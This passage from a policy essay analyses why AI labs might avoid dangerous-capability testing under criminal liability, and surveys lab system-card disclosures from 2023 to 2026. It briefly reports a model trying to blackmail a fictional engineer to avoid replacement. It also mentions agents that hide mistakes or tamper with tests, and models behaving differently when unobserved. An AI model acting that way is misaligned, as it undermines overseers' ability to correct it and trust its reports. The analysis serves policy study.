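Most of the $2.9 million is the price of the test, but the lab would refuse even a free test. Suppose the model has the capability. If the lab finds it, the lab spends $30 million on the fix and still faces a 1% chance of losing $3 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. If the lab never finds it, the lab faces a 5% chance of losing $1.1 billion, for an expected cost of $55 million. Finding the capability therefore makes the lab $5 million worse off on average, and a better test would increase the lab's expected loss by finding the capability more often.

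Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) call this kind of choice "Strategic Information Asceticism": deliberately declining information that is available at a reasonable cost because of how outsiders would react to it. Their examples include colleges that avoid collecting all their applicants' test scores so that they can report higher medians. Refusing the free test would qualify, but skipping the test only because it cost $2 million would not.

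The result reverses if the lab pays the $2 billion penalty whether or not it knew about the capability. Not testing then costs 0.2 × 0.05 × $3 billion, or $30 million. Testing costs $15.8 million, made up of $2 million for the test, $5.4 million for fixes, $5.4 million for harm after a fix and $3 million for harm from a missed capability. The difference between the penalties for knowing and not knowing is therefore what discourages testing. With no penalty at all, not testing would cost $10 million and testing $10.2 million, so a penalty of $28 million that applied regardless of knowledge would be enough to make testing cheaper.

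Larger losses from other sources also favour testing. Under the rule where knowledge raises the penalty, with *L* as the other losses in millions of dollars, not testing costs 0.01 × (*L* + 100), or 1 + 0.01*L*, and testing costs 11.1 + 0.0028*L*. These are equal when 0.0072*L* = 10.1, so testing costs less once the other losses exceed about $1.4 billion. If a harm is large enough to destroy the company, the difference between the two penalties is irrelevant, since a bankrupt lab can't pay either. If the lab were worth $100 billion and any serious harm would ruin it, not testing would cost $1 billion in expectation, against about $287 million for testing. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for harms serious enough to lead to prosecution but not to ruin the company.

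In this example, the doctrine of wilful blindness would remove the saving from ignorance if a lab that skipped the test had a 15% chance of paying the higher penalty anyway. It would be harder to make testing worthwhile by offering a defence to labs that found the danger and fixed it. If the defence spared them the $2 billion penalty, testing would pay only if the defence succeeded at least 81% of the time, and a lawyer unsure how a jury would see the fix might not promise that. A legal duty to test would need an expected fine of more than $2.9 million for ignoring it, nearly three times the most that California can charge for one violation of its law on safety frameworks.

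With different numbers, the lab could easily have chosen to test. It would do so if the penalty for a known danger were below about $390 million, or if the fix were much cheaper, with everything else unchanged. The example also assumes that a test result is either right or missing. Real evaluations produce ambiguous scores, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that noisy information is worth less. An ambiguous score might be the worst thing for a lab to have on file, because it could prove that the lab was aware of a risk without showing engineers what to fix.

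### An executive facing prison

A company can average its gains and losses over many releases. An executive can't average out a prison sentence, insure against it or pass it on to shareholders, which is partly why prosecutors aim at individuals. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, describes managers as prime targets because of their leverage over employees, and says civil liability and private pay arrangements have limited effects on how managers behave. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that supports him on civil liability, finding only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had paid anything from their own pockets.

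Suppose the invented lab faces the $2 billion penalty whether or not it knew of the danger, so that testing saves the company $14.2 million. Its chief executive owns 0.1% of the shares, so her share of the saving is $14,200. Suppose also that she can go to prison only if she knew of the danger, and that prosecutors would convict her in half the cases where a known danger caused harm. Testing then gives her a 0.09% chance of prison, compared with none if the lab doesn't test. She would accept that risk for $14,200 only if she valued staying out of prison at less than about $16 million. Many rich people would value it at more, and a chief executive who did would oppose the test even if she agreed that it would save the company money.

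Her calculation leaves out her job and reputation, which she would probably lose after a disaster whatever she had known. Disaster is more than three times as likely without the test, so counting those losses would give her more reason to test. She may also not want to hurt people. But a damaging report makes an investigation more likely to reach her, even if she is never convicted, and that gives her a reason not to test.

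If her liability did not depend on knowledge, as under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the threat of prison would encourage her to test, because testing would reduce the chance of harm from 1% to 0.28%. Prison strengthens whichever incentive the mental element of the offence creates, so a badly drafted offence aimed at individuals would do more damage than a badly drafted fine.

She could instead let the company run the test and make sure that the results stop two levels below her. That protects her as long as a court doesn't find wilful blindness, but it doesn't protect the company, which still has the report. It can also defeat the purpose of testing, because the person who knows why the fix is needed may lack the authority to spend the $30 million it costs in the invented example.

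### Which tests a lab could drop

A lab can skip a test only if it can build and sell the model without the information. Coding ability is the clearest case where it can't. Developers compare models on programming tasks throughout training, use the scores to choose between versions, and advertise them to customers. A model that can read a large codebase, find an error and write a patch has most of the skills needed to find and exploit a security flaw, and many customers buy models to look for flaws in their own systems. A lab that cancelled its cyber range tests wouldn't know how well the model could carry out a complete simulated attack, but its staff would still know that the model was good at the component skills, and prosecutors could prove much of what they needed from the lab's marketing files.

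Labs also have to test agents for some kinds of bad behavior, because an agent that ignores instructions, hides its mistakes or tampers with its tests is a bad product. They don't have to test for subtler problems, such as whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching, and those tests take specialists to design.

Trials of biological assistance are much easier to drop. In a typical trial, researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well they do on steps relevant to making a pathogen. The trial needs recruits, expert graders, ethical review and tight security around the materials, and almost none of that improves the product. Without the trial, a lab would still learn from ordinary science benchmarks that its model knew a lot of biology, but not whether the model could help a novice with it,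 and the lab could truthfully say that it didn't know. In the terms of the invented example, the test is expensive, the fix might mean refusing legitimate biologists, and few customers would notice if the lab stopped testing.

A lab can also cut deep elicitation without cutting the rest of its testing. Labs already work hard to draw out a model's best performance at coding, because customers pay for it. The extra work for dangerous tasks has little commercial use, and a lab can skip any of it and still publish a page with the same heading and a reassuring score.

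Cutting elicitation looks better from outside than cancelling the test, and it can be the cheaper choice. Suppose the invented lab could buy a weaker test for $500,000 that catches the capability 30% of the time. Under the rule that punishes knowledge, the lab's total expected cost would be $11.8 million with the weak test, $13.9 million with the good test and $11 million with no test. If customers want to see some test but can't judge its quality, the weak test becomes the lab's best choice once it brings in more than $800,000 of extra business. The chance of serious harm would then be about 0.76%, nearly three times the figure with the good test.

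To tell whether weak testing caused a low score, an outsider would need access to the model and enough staff time to rerun the test with more effort. Even then, the choices that lowered the score usually have innocent explanations, such as a launch date, and the engineer who made them may not have been thinking about the law. A lawyer who wants modest testing and a product manager who wants a quick release would push for the same decision, so even the lab's own files might not show which of them caused it.

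### Engineers who did not read patents

American patent law has long given companies a reason not to read patents. A company that makes, uses or sells a patented invention infringes the patent even if it has never heard of it. But judges may award up to triple damages, and they normally increase damages only for wilful infringement, which requires the company to have known about the patent. In 1983 the federal appeals court for patent cases also ruled, in *Underwater Devices v. Morrison-Knudsen*, that a company with actual notice of someone else's patent had to take care to find out whether it was infringing, which usually meant paying for a lawyer's opinion. Reading a patent could therefore lead to legal fees and higher damages, and some company lawyers told engineers not to do it.

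At Federal Trade Commission hearings on patents and competition in 2002, some participants said they didn't read competitors' patents because they feared triple damages. The commission thought the problem serious enough to recommend, in 2003, that a company should face wilfulness claims only if it had received written notice from the patent's owner or had deliberately copied an invention it knew to be patented.

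This is good evidence that the advice existed and had a legal reason, but weak evidence of how much difference it made. The witnesses were describing their own practices, and some of them worked for companies that wanted weaker patents. Engineers also have other reasons to avoid reading patents, because patents are numerous, written in legal language and often vague about what they cover. An engineer who never reads one may therefore not be following legal advice. The courts have since made wilfulness harder to prove, in 2007, and then easier, in 2016, so a company's legal advice and its engineers' habits may also reflect different periods of law.

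The parallel with patents is closest for tests that a lab can drop. A lab can sell a chatbot without running a biology trial, just as an engineer can build a product without reading a rival's patent. In both cases, a dated document would show what the defendant knew and put it in a worse legal category. Large, respectable companies have openly chosen not to read patents, on legal advice, to avoid triple damages, so it is hard to dismiss defensive ignorance as something that happens only in economists' models.

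Patents are a poor guide in other ways. A patent search rarely prevents a disaster, and infringing unknowingly costs a company little beyond the damages, whereas a lab whose agent attacks a hospital stands to lose much more than the penalty. The hypothetical lab would therefore still test if the penalty for a known danger were three times the penalty for an unknown one. If those penalties were $300 million and $100 million, its expected cost would be $10.8 million with testing and $11 million without. A patent owner can also make a company aware of a patent by sending it a letter. An outsider who finds a dangerous capability in a lab's model could likewise notify the lab, but only after getting access to the model and doing the work that the lab had avoided.

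### Security chiefs after Joe Sullivan's conviction

The conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is a more direct example of personal criminal liability. In 2016 intruders copied data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the commission shortly before he learned of the new breach. Uber paid the intruders $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a felony that one knows about. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

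The verdict alarmed security chiefs, some of whom thought a colleague had been punished for a decision that other executives had shared. Many publicly asked for protection from personal liability, including coverage under their companies' insurance for directors and officers, written promises that the company would pay their legal costs, and a say for lawyers and other executives in decisions about disclosure. These measures would spread the responsibility for handling a breach without reducing the effort to detect one.

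That response makes sense given what Sullivan did wrong. He would have committed neither offence if Uber had told the commission about the breach, so the case gave security chiefs a reason to report what they found. A chief who took the opposite lesson and kept fewer logs would have gained little, since stolen data tends to surface anyway, and customers, the press or the thieves may announce the breach. But we can't tell from statements of alarm whether anyone looked less hard for security problems. A security chief who cancelled an intrusion test to avoid a bad report would have no reason to say so in public, and companies cut testing budgets for many other reasons.

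The closest equivalent to Sullivan's case at a frontier lab would be an executive who learned from a test that a model was dangerous and then lied to investigators about it. His case gives no reason to think prosecutors would charge an executive merely for having the test result. The timing also differs, because Sullivan concealed an event that had already happened, while a capability evaluation concerns harm that may never occur and that the lab can still prevent by delaying the release.

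A civil case a year later is closer to the problem of system cards. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, and its chief security officer, Timothy Brown. The commission compared the security statement on the company's website with what employees had written in internal assessments and messages. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. While the case was pending, a cautious security chief could avoid the same trouble by publishing a more modest statement or by asking staff to be less frank in writing. The second response would worry anyone who relies on a lab's internal tests, because the lab would keep testing but record the results less honestly.

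## What labs published about their tests, 2023 to 2026

If fear of the law were changing how labs test, outsiders would probably notice it first in the documents that labs publish with their models. Some of those documents have grown much longer since 2023, but labs published others late or not at all. The best-known gaps date from the spring and summer of 2025, before any American prosecutor had announced a criminal investigation of a frontier lab, so they are a useful baseline for how much labs leave out when no such investigation has been announced.

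### From GPT-4 to the promises made in Seoul

The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was surprisingly frank. OpenAI had asked more than fifty outside experts, including specialists in cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack the model. The card showed harmful answers from an early version, before safety training, next to answers from the released version. It also reported that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and had found it ineffective at this. In the accompanying technical report, however, OpenAI refused to describe the model's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety.

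In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model on its safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as they could responsibly disclose them. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a weaker model with no report without breaking it.

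President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required labs to report test results to the government, but not to the public, for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a few months before the gaps in publication began.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, now including xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they applied the frameworks, except where this would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The exceptions did not include legal liability. The deadline seems to have had some effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* dates the company's first framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and its second to 4 February 2025,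 six days before the Paris summit opened. Neither set of promises carried a penalty for breaking them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked why, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the model had gone through pre-release testing, including what the company calls assurance evaluations, and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card. Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had meanwhile said the company considered the release experimental, although anyone could use the model.

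Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in mid-April, about three weeks after the model, and critics thought it too thin. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", and the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, updated in May, schedules that report for after the family's general release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the base model. The full report appeared in June, almost three months after the public began using the model. It covered biological and other weapons, hacking, AI research and deceptive behaviour, and Google concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels.

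OpenAI chose not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 at all. It released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said no card would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When the model reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's head of safety systems added that it brought no new ways of interacting and was less intelligent than o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI was still able and willing to write system cards, since it had published a long one for o3 two days after releasing GPT-4.1. Its reason for omitting the card was consistent with the scope of the White House commitments. But OpenAI sold GPT-4.1 largely as a coding model, and a model that is weaker overall can still be good enough at code to warrant a cyber test.

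xAI went furthest. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a date that Microsoft's *Grok 4* page confirms. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out eight days later that the model had no system card, despite Musk's many warnings about AI. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but xAI did not publish the results at that point and does not seem to have given a reason. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It groups its tests under abuse potential, "concerning propensities" such as deception, and dual-use capabilities, meaning skills with both harmless and harmful uses.

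The companies' explanations differ, but Google and an adviser to xAI both stressed that the tests had been done. This makes legal caution a less likely explanation for the gaps, because a lab that fears a prosecutor will ask what it knew gains very little by announcing that it has results and withholding them. The announcement reveals that the evidence exists, and the lab gets no credit for openness.

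Other labs published worse news in the same months. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of more than a hundred pages, which described an experiment in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also announced stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published on 17 July, just over a week after Grok 4 came out, treated that product as "High" in biology, the first OpenAI product to get that rating. Both companies put in writing that their products might be dangerous in a way prosecutors would easily understand.

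The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates what seven labs had disclosed by the middle of that year, and the disclosures varied widely. For Claude Opus 4, the institute, an advocacy group, counted more than ten evaluations on biology and chemistry, including a trial of whether the model helped people acquire a bioweapon, red-teaming (simulated attack) by experts from Deloitte, and tests of whether the model could get orders past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use. It found a moderate level of detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro and nothing for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American criminal law can hardly explain DeepSeek's silence, so labs evidently can have other reasons for publishing nothing.

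### What the transparency index can and cannot show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to score companies' disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started it in October 2023. They give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what went into a model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself and its release, and what happens once people use it. Most do not concern dangerous capabilities.

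The first edition scored ten companies. Fortune (2023) reported an average of 37 and a top score of 54. The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to about 41 in December 2025. Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
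| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

Mistral's score fell 37 points between 2024 and 2025. IBM's rose to 95, the highest any company has received, and Writer's also rose. Both companies sell mainly to businesses. xAI entered the index in 2025 with 14 points, tied for last place with the image company Midjourney. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, still treated the 2025 edition as the latest in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published on 13 October.

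*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a largely rewritten set of questions, so the fall from 58 to 41 should not be read as a measure of growing secrecy. Of its 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones and nine are unchanged. Several are also harder to satisfy than before. In 2024 a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

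The way the researchers gathered information changed too. In 2024 the companies sent in their own reports, often with previously unpublished facts, which accounted for much of that year's improvement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to send a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Anthropic was one of those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents. We can learn almost nothing about Anthropic from a five-point drop under those conditions. Meta's 29-point drop is harder to attribute to method alone, and the researchers did find cases where a company no longer disclosed something it once had.

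The index's five risk indicators matter more for the question of testing than its totals do. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied three of them, Google and Meta one each, and xAI none. OpenAI's total was low mainly because it scored at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. The index therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI had become unusually secretive about danger, even though its total fell 14 points.

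Wan and colleagues found that twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. They suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while reporting risks "could increase liability" and invite lawsuits. This liability concern is close to the worry about criminal exposure, but it is about publishing results rather than running tests, and they offer it as a likely motive without testing it. The sales motive would explain the gap on its own, since biology trials don't attract customers the way coding scores do.

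The index also omits the events that caused most of the criticism in 2025, because the researchers score one flagship model per company. For OpenAI they scored o3, which had a system card, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 did not lower the company's score. For xAI they scored Grok 3, so the six weeks in which Grok 4 had no card did not affect its score.

### Laws that require publication

Labs published system cards voluntarily until August 2025, when the first legal duties took effect. Comparisons became harder after that because a lab might have published a long system card only to comply with the law.

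The European Union's AI Act came first, and since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Most of this information goes to the EU's AI Office, and developers have no general duty to publish it. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, a company sends the office a detailed report on each model and publishes a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers under these rules in August 2026.

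California went further on publication with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act grew partly out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom had requested in September 2024. The report found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled norms of disclosure, and listed testing before release among the subjects on which the public knew too little.

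Besides the safety framework, the act requires a large developer to publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company can no longer avoid reporting on a model by declaring it less intelligent than its best one. Labelling a model "experimental" does not exempt it either. If the act had been in force in 2025, Google and xAI could not have lawfully postponed their reports on models of that size.

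Labs still have a good deal of freedom in what they publish. The act requires only summaries, which can be three sentences long, and a company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but it gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer vague statements to precise ones.

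When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, it will add a similar duty to publish a framework and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

xAI's documents show how closely some labs follow the legal calendar. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the California law took effect, and quotes the statute's own list of catastrophic risks, down to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". But xAI had already returned to publishing before that. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day that model came out. Public criticism over Grok 4 probably accounts for part of the change and the approaching law for another part, and the EU rules had begun to apply less than three weeks before the late Grok 4 card. Nobody outside the company can separate these influences.

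The duty to publish a framework doesn't stop a lab from weakening it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that the Future of Life Institute had given no company more than a C+ in its latest safety index, and that its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments. Edits can also be hard to notice, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks. California now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within thirty days.

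### The main releases of 2026

The table lists the year's main models in order of release. An asterisk marks an entry based on the lab's usual practice or its safety framework, so that entry is not evidence that the practice continued. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a system card on the day of release.

| Model | Released | Lab's report | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February | System card, same day | Hacking (treated as High), biology, AI self-improvement |
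| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | February, as a public beta | System card dated 7 April | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; loss of control |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February | Model card, same day | Hacking (alert threshold reached); weapons, manipulation, AI research, loss of control* |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April, to selected organisations | System card, same day | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misaligned behaviour |
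| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | Safety & Preparedness Report | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | System card, same day* | As for Mythos Preview* |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August | Model card, same day* | Hacking, biology, jailbreaks, refusal of weapons requests, mental health |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September, to selected organisations first | System card, same day* | Hacking (rated Critical); biology, AI self-improvement* |
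| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | System card, same day* | As for Mythos Preview* |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September, restricted access | Model card, last updated 13 October | As for Gemini 3.1 Pro* |

The date for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists when each card was last changed, so the first version may be older. xAI's most recent card appears to be for Grok 4.6. No card has been found for its successor, Grok 4.7, but that is much weaker evidence than the confirmed six weeks without a card after Grok 4's release.

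Grok 4.20 is the only clear delay in the table. People could use the beta for several weeks before xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared, much as they had used Google's "experimental" Gemini a year earlier. Google published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro with the model in November 2025, and thezvi, a newsletter that reviews most major system cards, welcomed the change from Google's earlier practice of waiting a month or more. Google also wrote a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, in which it explains which weapons scenarios it considered and concedes that its estimates of the harm are "highly uncertain".

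Labs have also kept publishing results that look bad. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which reproduces passages of Google's card, quotes the company as saying that the model is better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. The model has reached Google's "alert threshold", an early warning set below the critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, the highest level in its framework. The Hugging Face break-in had already made hacking by AI agents a matter for Congress, so a company trying to avoid leaving proof of what it knew would probably not have chosen that rating.

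Labs differ more on whether they name their outside testers. Five of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, disclosed whom they had contracted to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table lists the security firm Pattern Labs as having tested how well an OpenAI model could attack a network and avoid detection, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card names Apollo Research. Google has tended to mention outside testers without identifying them. The AI Agent Index recorded this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and thezvi complained about it again for Gemini 3. METR has measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the British government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release.

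A heading in a system card doesn't guarantee what the section contains. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and proposes a stricter test. A reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to an account of the remaining risk. If any link is missing, the reader has to trust the lab's judgement. By this standard, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* starts oddly. Its stated main purpose is to set out the model's capabilities in numbers and "to indicate where this model is most useful". The card still covers hacking, biology and jailbreaks, but the emphasis has moved towards the customer. Its list of safety subjects has no separate entry for harmful manipulation, which had its own section in the Grok 4.20 card, though the heading "behaviors" might include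 it.

### Competition, haste and the word "frontier"

The gaps of 2025 have several explanations that don't involve prosecutors, and each fits some cases better than others.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro delay is the one that haste explains best. Google had run tests, said that a card was on the way and published one about three weeks after the launch, and by the end of the year it was publishing on time. A legal threat doesn't usually go away in three weeks. Writing up results properly takes time, and a product team with a finished model doesn't like to wait. Haste could also explain Grok 4's delay, although six weeks is a long time to finish a short card. xAI had scored none of the index's five points on risk a few months earlier, and may not have thought the card important until people complained.

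Competition is often the reason for the haste. Kierans and colleagues argue that rivalry pushes AI companies to advance capabilities quickly and do less thorough safety work. OpenAI acknowledged a related pressure in April 2025, the same week it released GPT-4.1, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. But competition explains a late card better than a missing one, since a lab can publish a card a month after launch without hurting its competitive position. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic, which was in the same race, published more than a hundred pages on the day of release.

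The narrow definition of "frontier" best explains why OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave that reason publicly, had a basis for it in the White House commitments, and published a card for its stronger model, o3, two days later. A lawyer trying to limit what the company knew, or admitted to knowing, would have worried far more about o3. The definition is a problem because the lab applies it to its own products. Google's "once per model family" and "experimental" also let the company decide which releases counted.

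Politics may have made it easier for labs to break their voluntary promises. Biden's executive order on AI was gone and the new administration disliked AI regulation, so a lab that broke a promise in April 2025 risked little beyond brief bad press.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that companies in the same industry, with much the same incentives, behave very differently, and concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much a company cares about it. The spread of scores on the transparency index, from 14 to 95, supports this, though less strongly for the frontier labs than it appears to. IBM, the top scorer, makes much smaller models and has much less to fear from a jury trial over bioweapons. It put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million.

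None of this rules out legal caution in 2025. Families had already begun to sue chatbot companies, starting with a mother's suit against Character.AI in October 2024 after her son's suicide, and company lawyers try to anticipate lawsuits. But those suits concerned conversations with vulnerable users, while the missing documents mostly concerned hacking, weapons and loss of control, so fear of similar suits would not easily explain the gaps.

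### What a retreat caused by legal fear would look like

AI companies have already become less open about their training data, probably in part because of legal risk. In February 2023 Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed the sources it had trained on, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July a group of writers sued Meta and used that list in their complaint. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2, and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the suit, and it also had commercial reasons to keep its sources secret, so the timing doesn't prove that the suit was the reason. But the rest of the industry also became less open. Wan and colleagues found that companies satisfied on average only 15% of the indicators on the properties of their data, and they name copyright litigation as one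 of the causes. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Companies withheld only the kind of information that plaintiffs were using, and they have done so for years. They went on publishing benchmark scores and terms of use, which, as Wan and colleagues note, can help a developer's defence in court. Meta stopped describing its training data but went on training with books from pirate libraries, as the court record later showed. If criminal exposure has the same effect, labs may well keep testing for dangerous capabilities even after they publish less about the results.

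The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect, and what happened in 2025.

| | Haste or competition | Fear of prosecution | The gaps of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | At a product launch | After an investigation, a charge or a new offence | At product launches |
| What goes missing | The whole document | Results on the danger that prosecutors care about | The whole document |
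| How long it lasts | Until someone finishes writing | As long as the threat does | Three weeks at Google, six at xAI, for good with GPT-4.1 |
| What the lab says about its tests | That they are done and a report is coming | As little as possible | Google and an adviser to xAI said the tests were done |
| Which labs | The least organised, or those under most pressure to launch | Those most exposed to prosecution, at about the same time | Three labs, months apart, with different reasons |

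Only the permanent omission for GPT-4.1 matches anything in the middle column, and OpenAI's public reason covers it.

California has required a report since January 2026, so a lab that feared prosecution could not repeat the gaps of 2025. It would have to cut material beyond the legal minimum instead. It could replace a hacking score with a statement that the model "did not reach" a threshold, or a list of twelve biology tests with a paragraph about biology. It could redact more and cite public safety, which the law allows, when its real reason was liability, which is not a permitted ground. It could also stop publishing transcripts like those in the GPT-4 system card, which are vivid and would look terrible in court.

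If criminal exposure made labs publish less about their tests, the subjects they cut should depend on the offence. If prosecutors concentrated on chatbots and children, labs would probably publish less detail about self-harm and sexual content, and their cyber-range results would not change. Under the agent bill, the pressure would be on hacking tests. A lab that cut back everything at once, including tests of no use to prosecutors, would more likely be saving money or in a hurry.

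Weaker elicitation would be the hardest change to detect. Readers could notice it only if labs always published the number of attempts, the tools used and whether the model could still refuse, and most labs don't. Of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index, only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

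## Outside evaluators, lawyers and government testers

An outsider with access to a lab's model can rerun a test with more effort, and one with access to the lab's files can see what its engineers found. Frontier labs already give some of this access to contractors, nonprofits and governments. A lab that wanted to avoid creating evidence would have to limit what these outsiders learn, or hide the results by having one of them keep them.

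Having someone else hold a lab's test reports does little on its own to keep them from a grand jury. The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination doesn't cover corporations, so a grand jury can demand the reports from the lab. It can also demand copies from a contractor or a nonprofit, and a promise of confidentiality is no defence to a subpoena. The main exception is legal privilege, which lets a client keep some dealings with its lawyers secret even from a court. The table compares four arrangements, based on the terms known in early December 2026.

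| Who runs the test | Who holds the results | Who may publish | What the lab can block | Could an American prosecutor get them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working for the lab's lawyers | The lab and its lawyers | The lab | Everything | Not the report, if a judge accepts the privilege; the facts, yes |
| A hired contractor | The lab and the contractor | The contractor, with the lab's consent | Anything confidential | Yes, from either |
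| An independent evaluator with strong terms, such as METR at Anthropic | The evaluator and the lab | The evaluator | Confidential passages, but not conclusions | Yes, from either, including the redacted passages |
| A government institute | The institute, and the lab if the institute shares them | The institute | Access to the model, since taking part is voluntary | Federal prosecutors probably could; state prosecutors would do better to ask the lab |

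### Tests run for the lawyers

In American law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects documents that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect litigation. If a lab's law firm hires engineers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and uses their report to advise the lab on its legal position, both protections might apply. Since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), courts have accepted that a lawyer may need an expert to understand a client's affairs.

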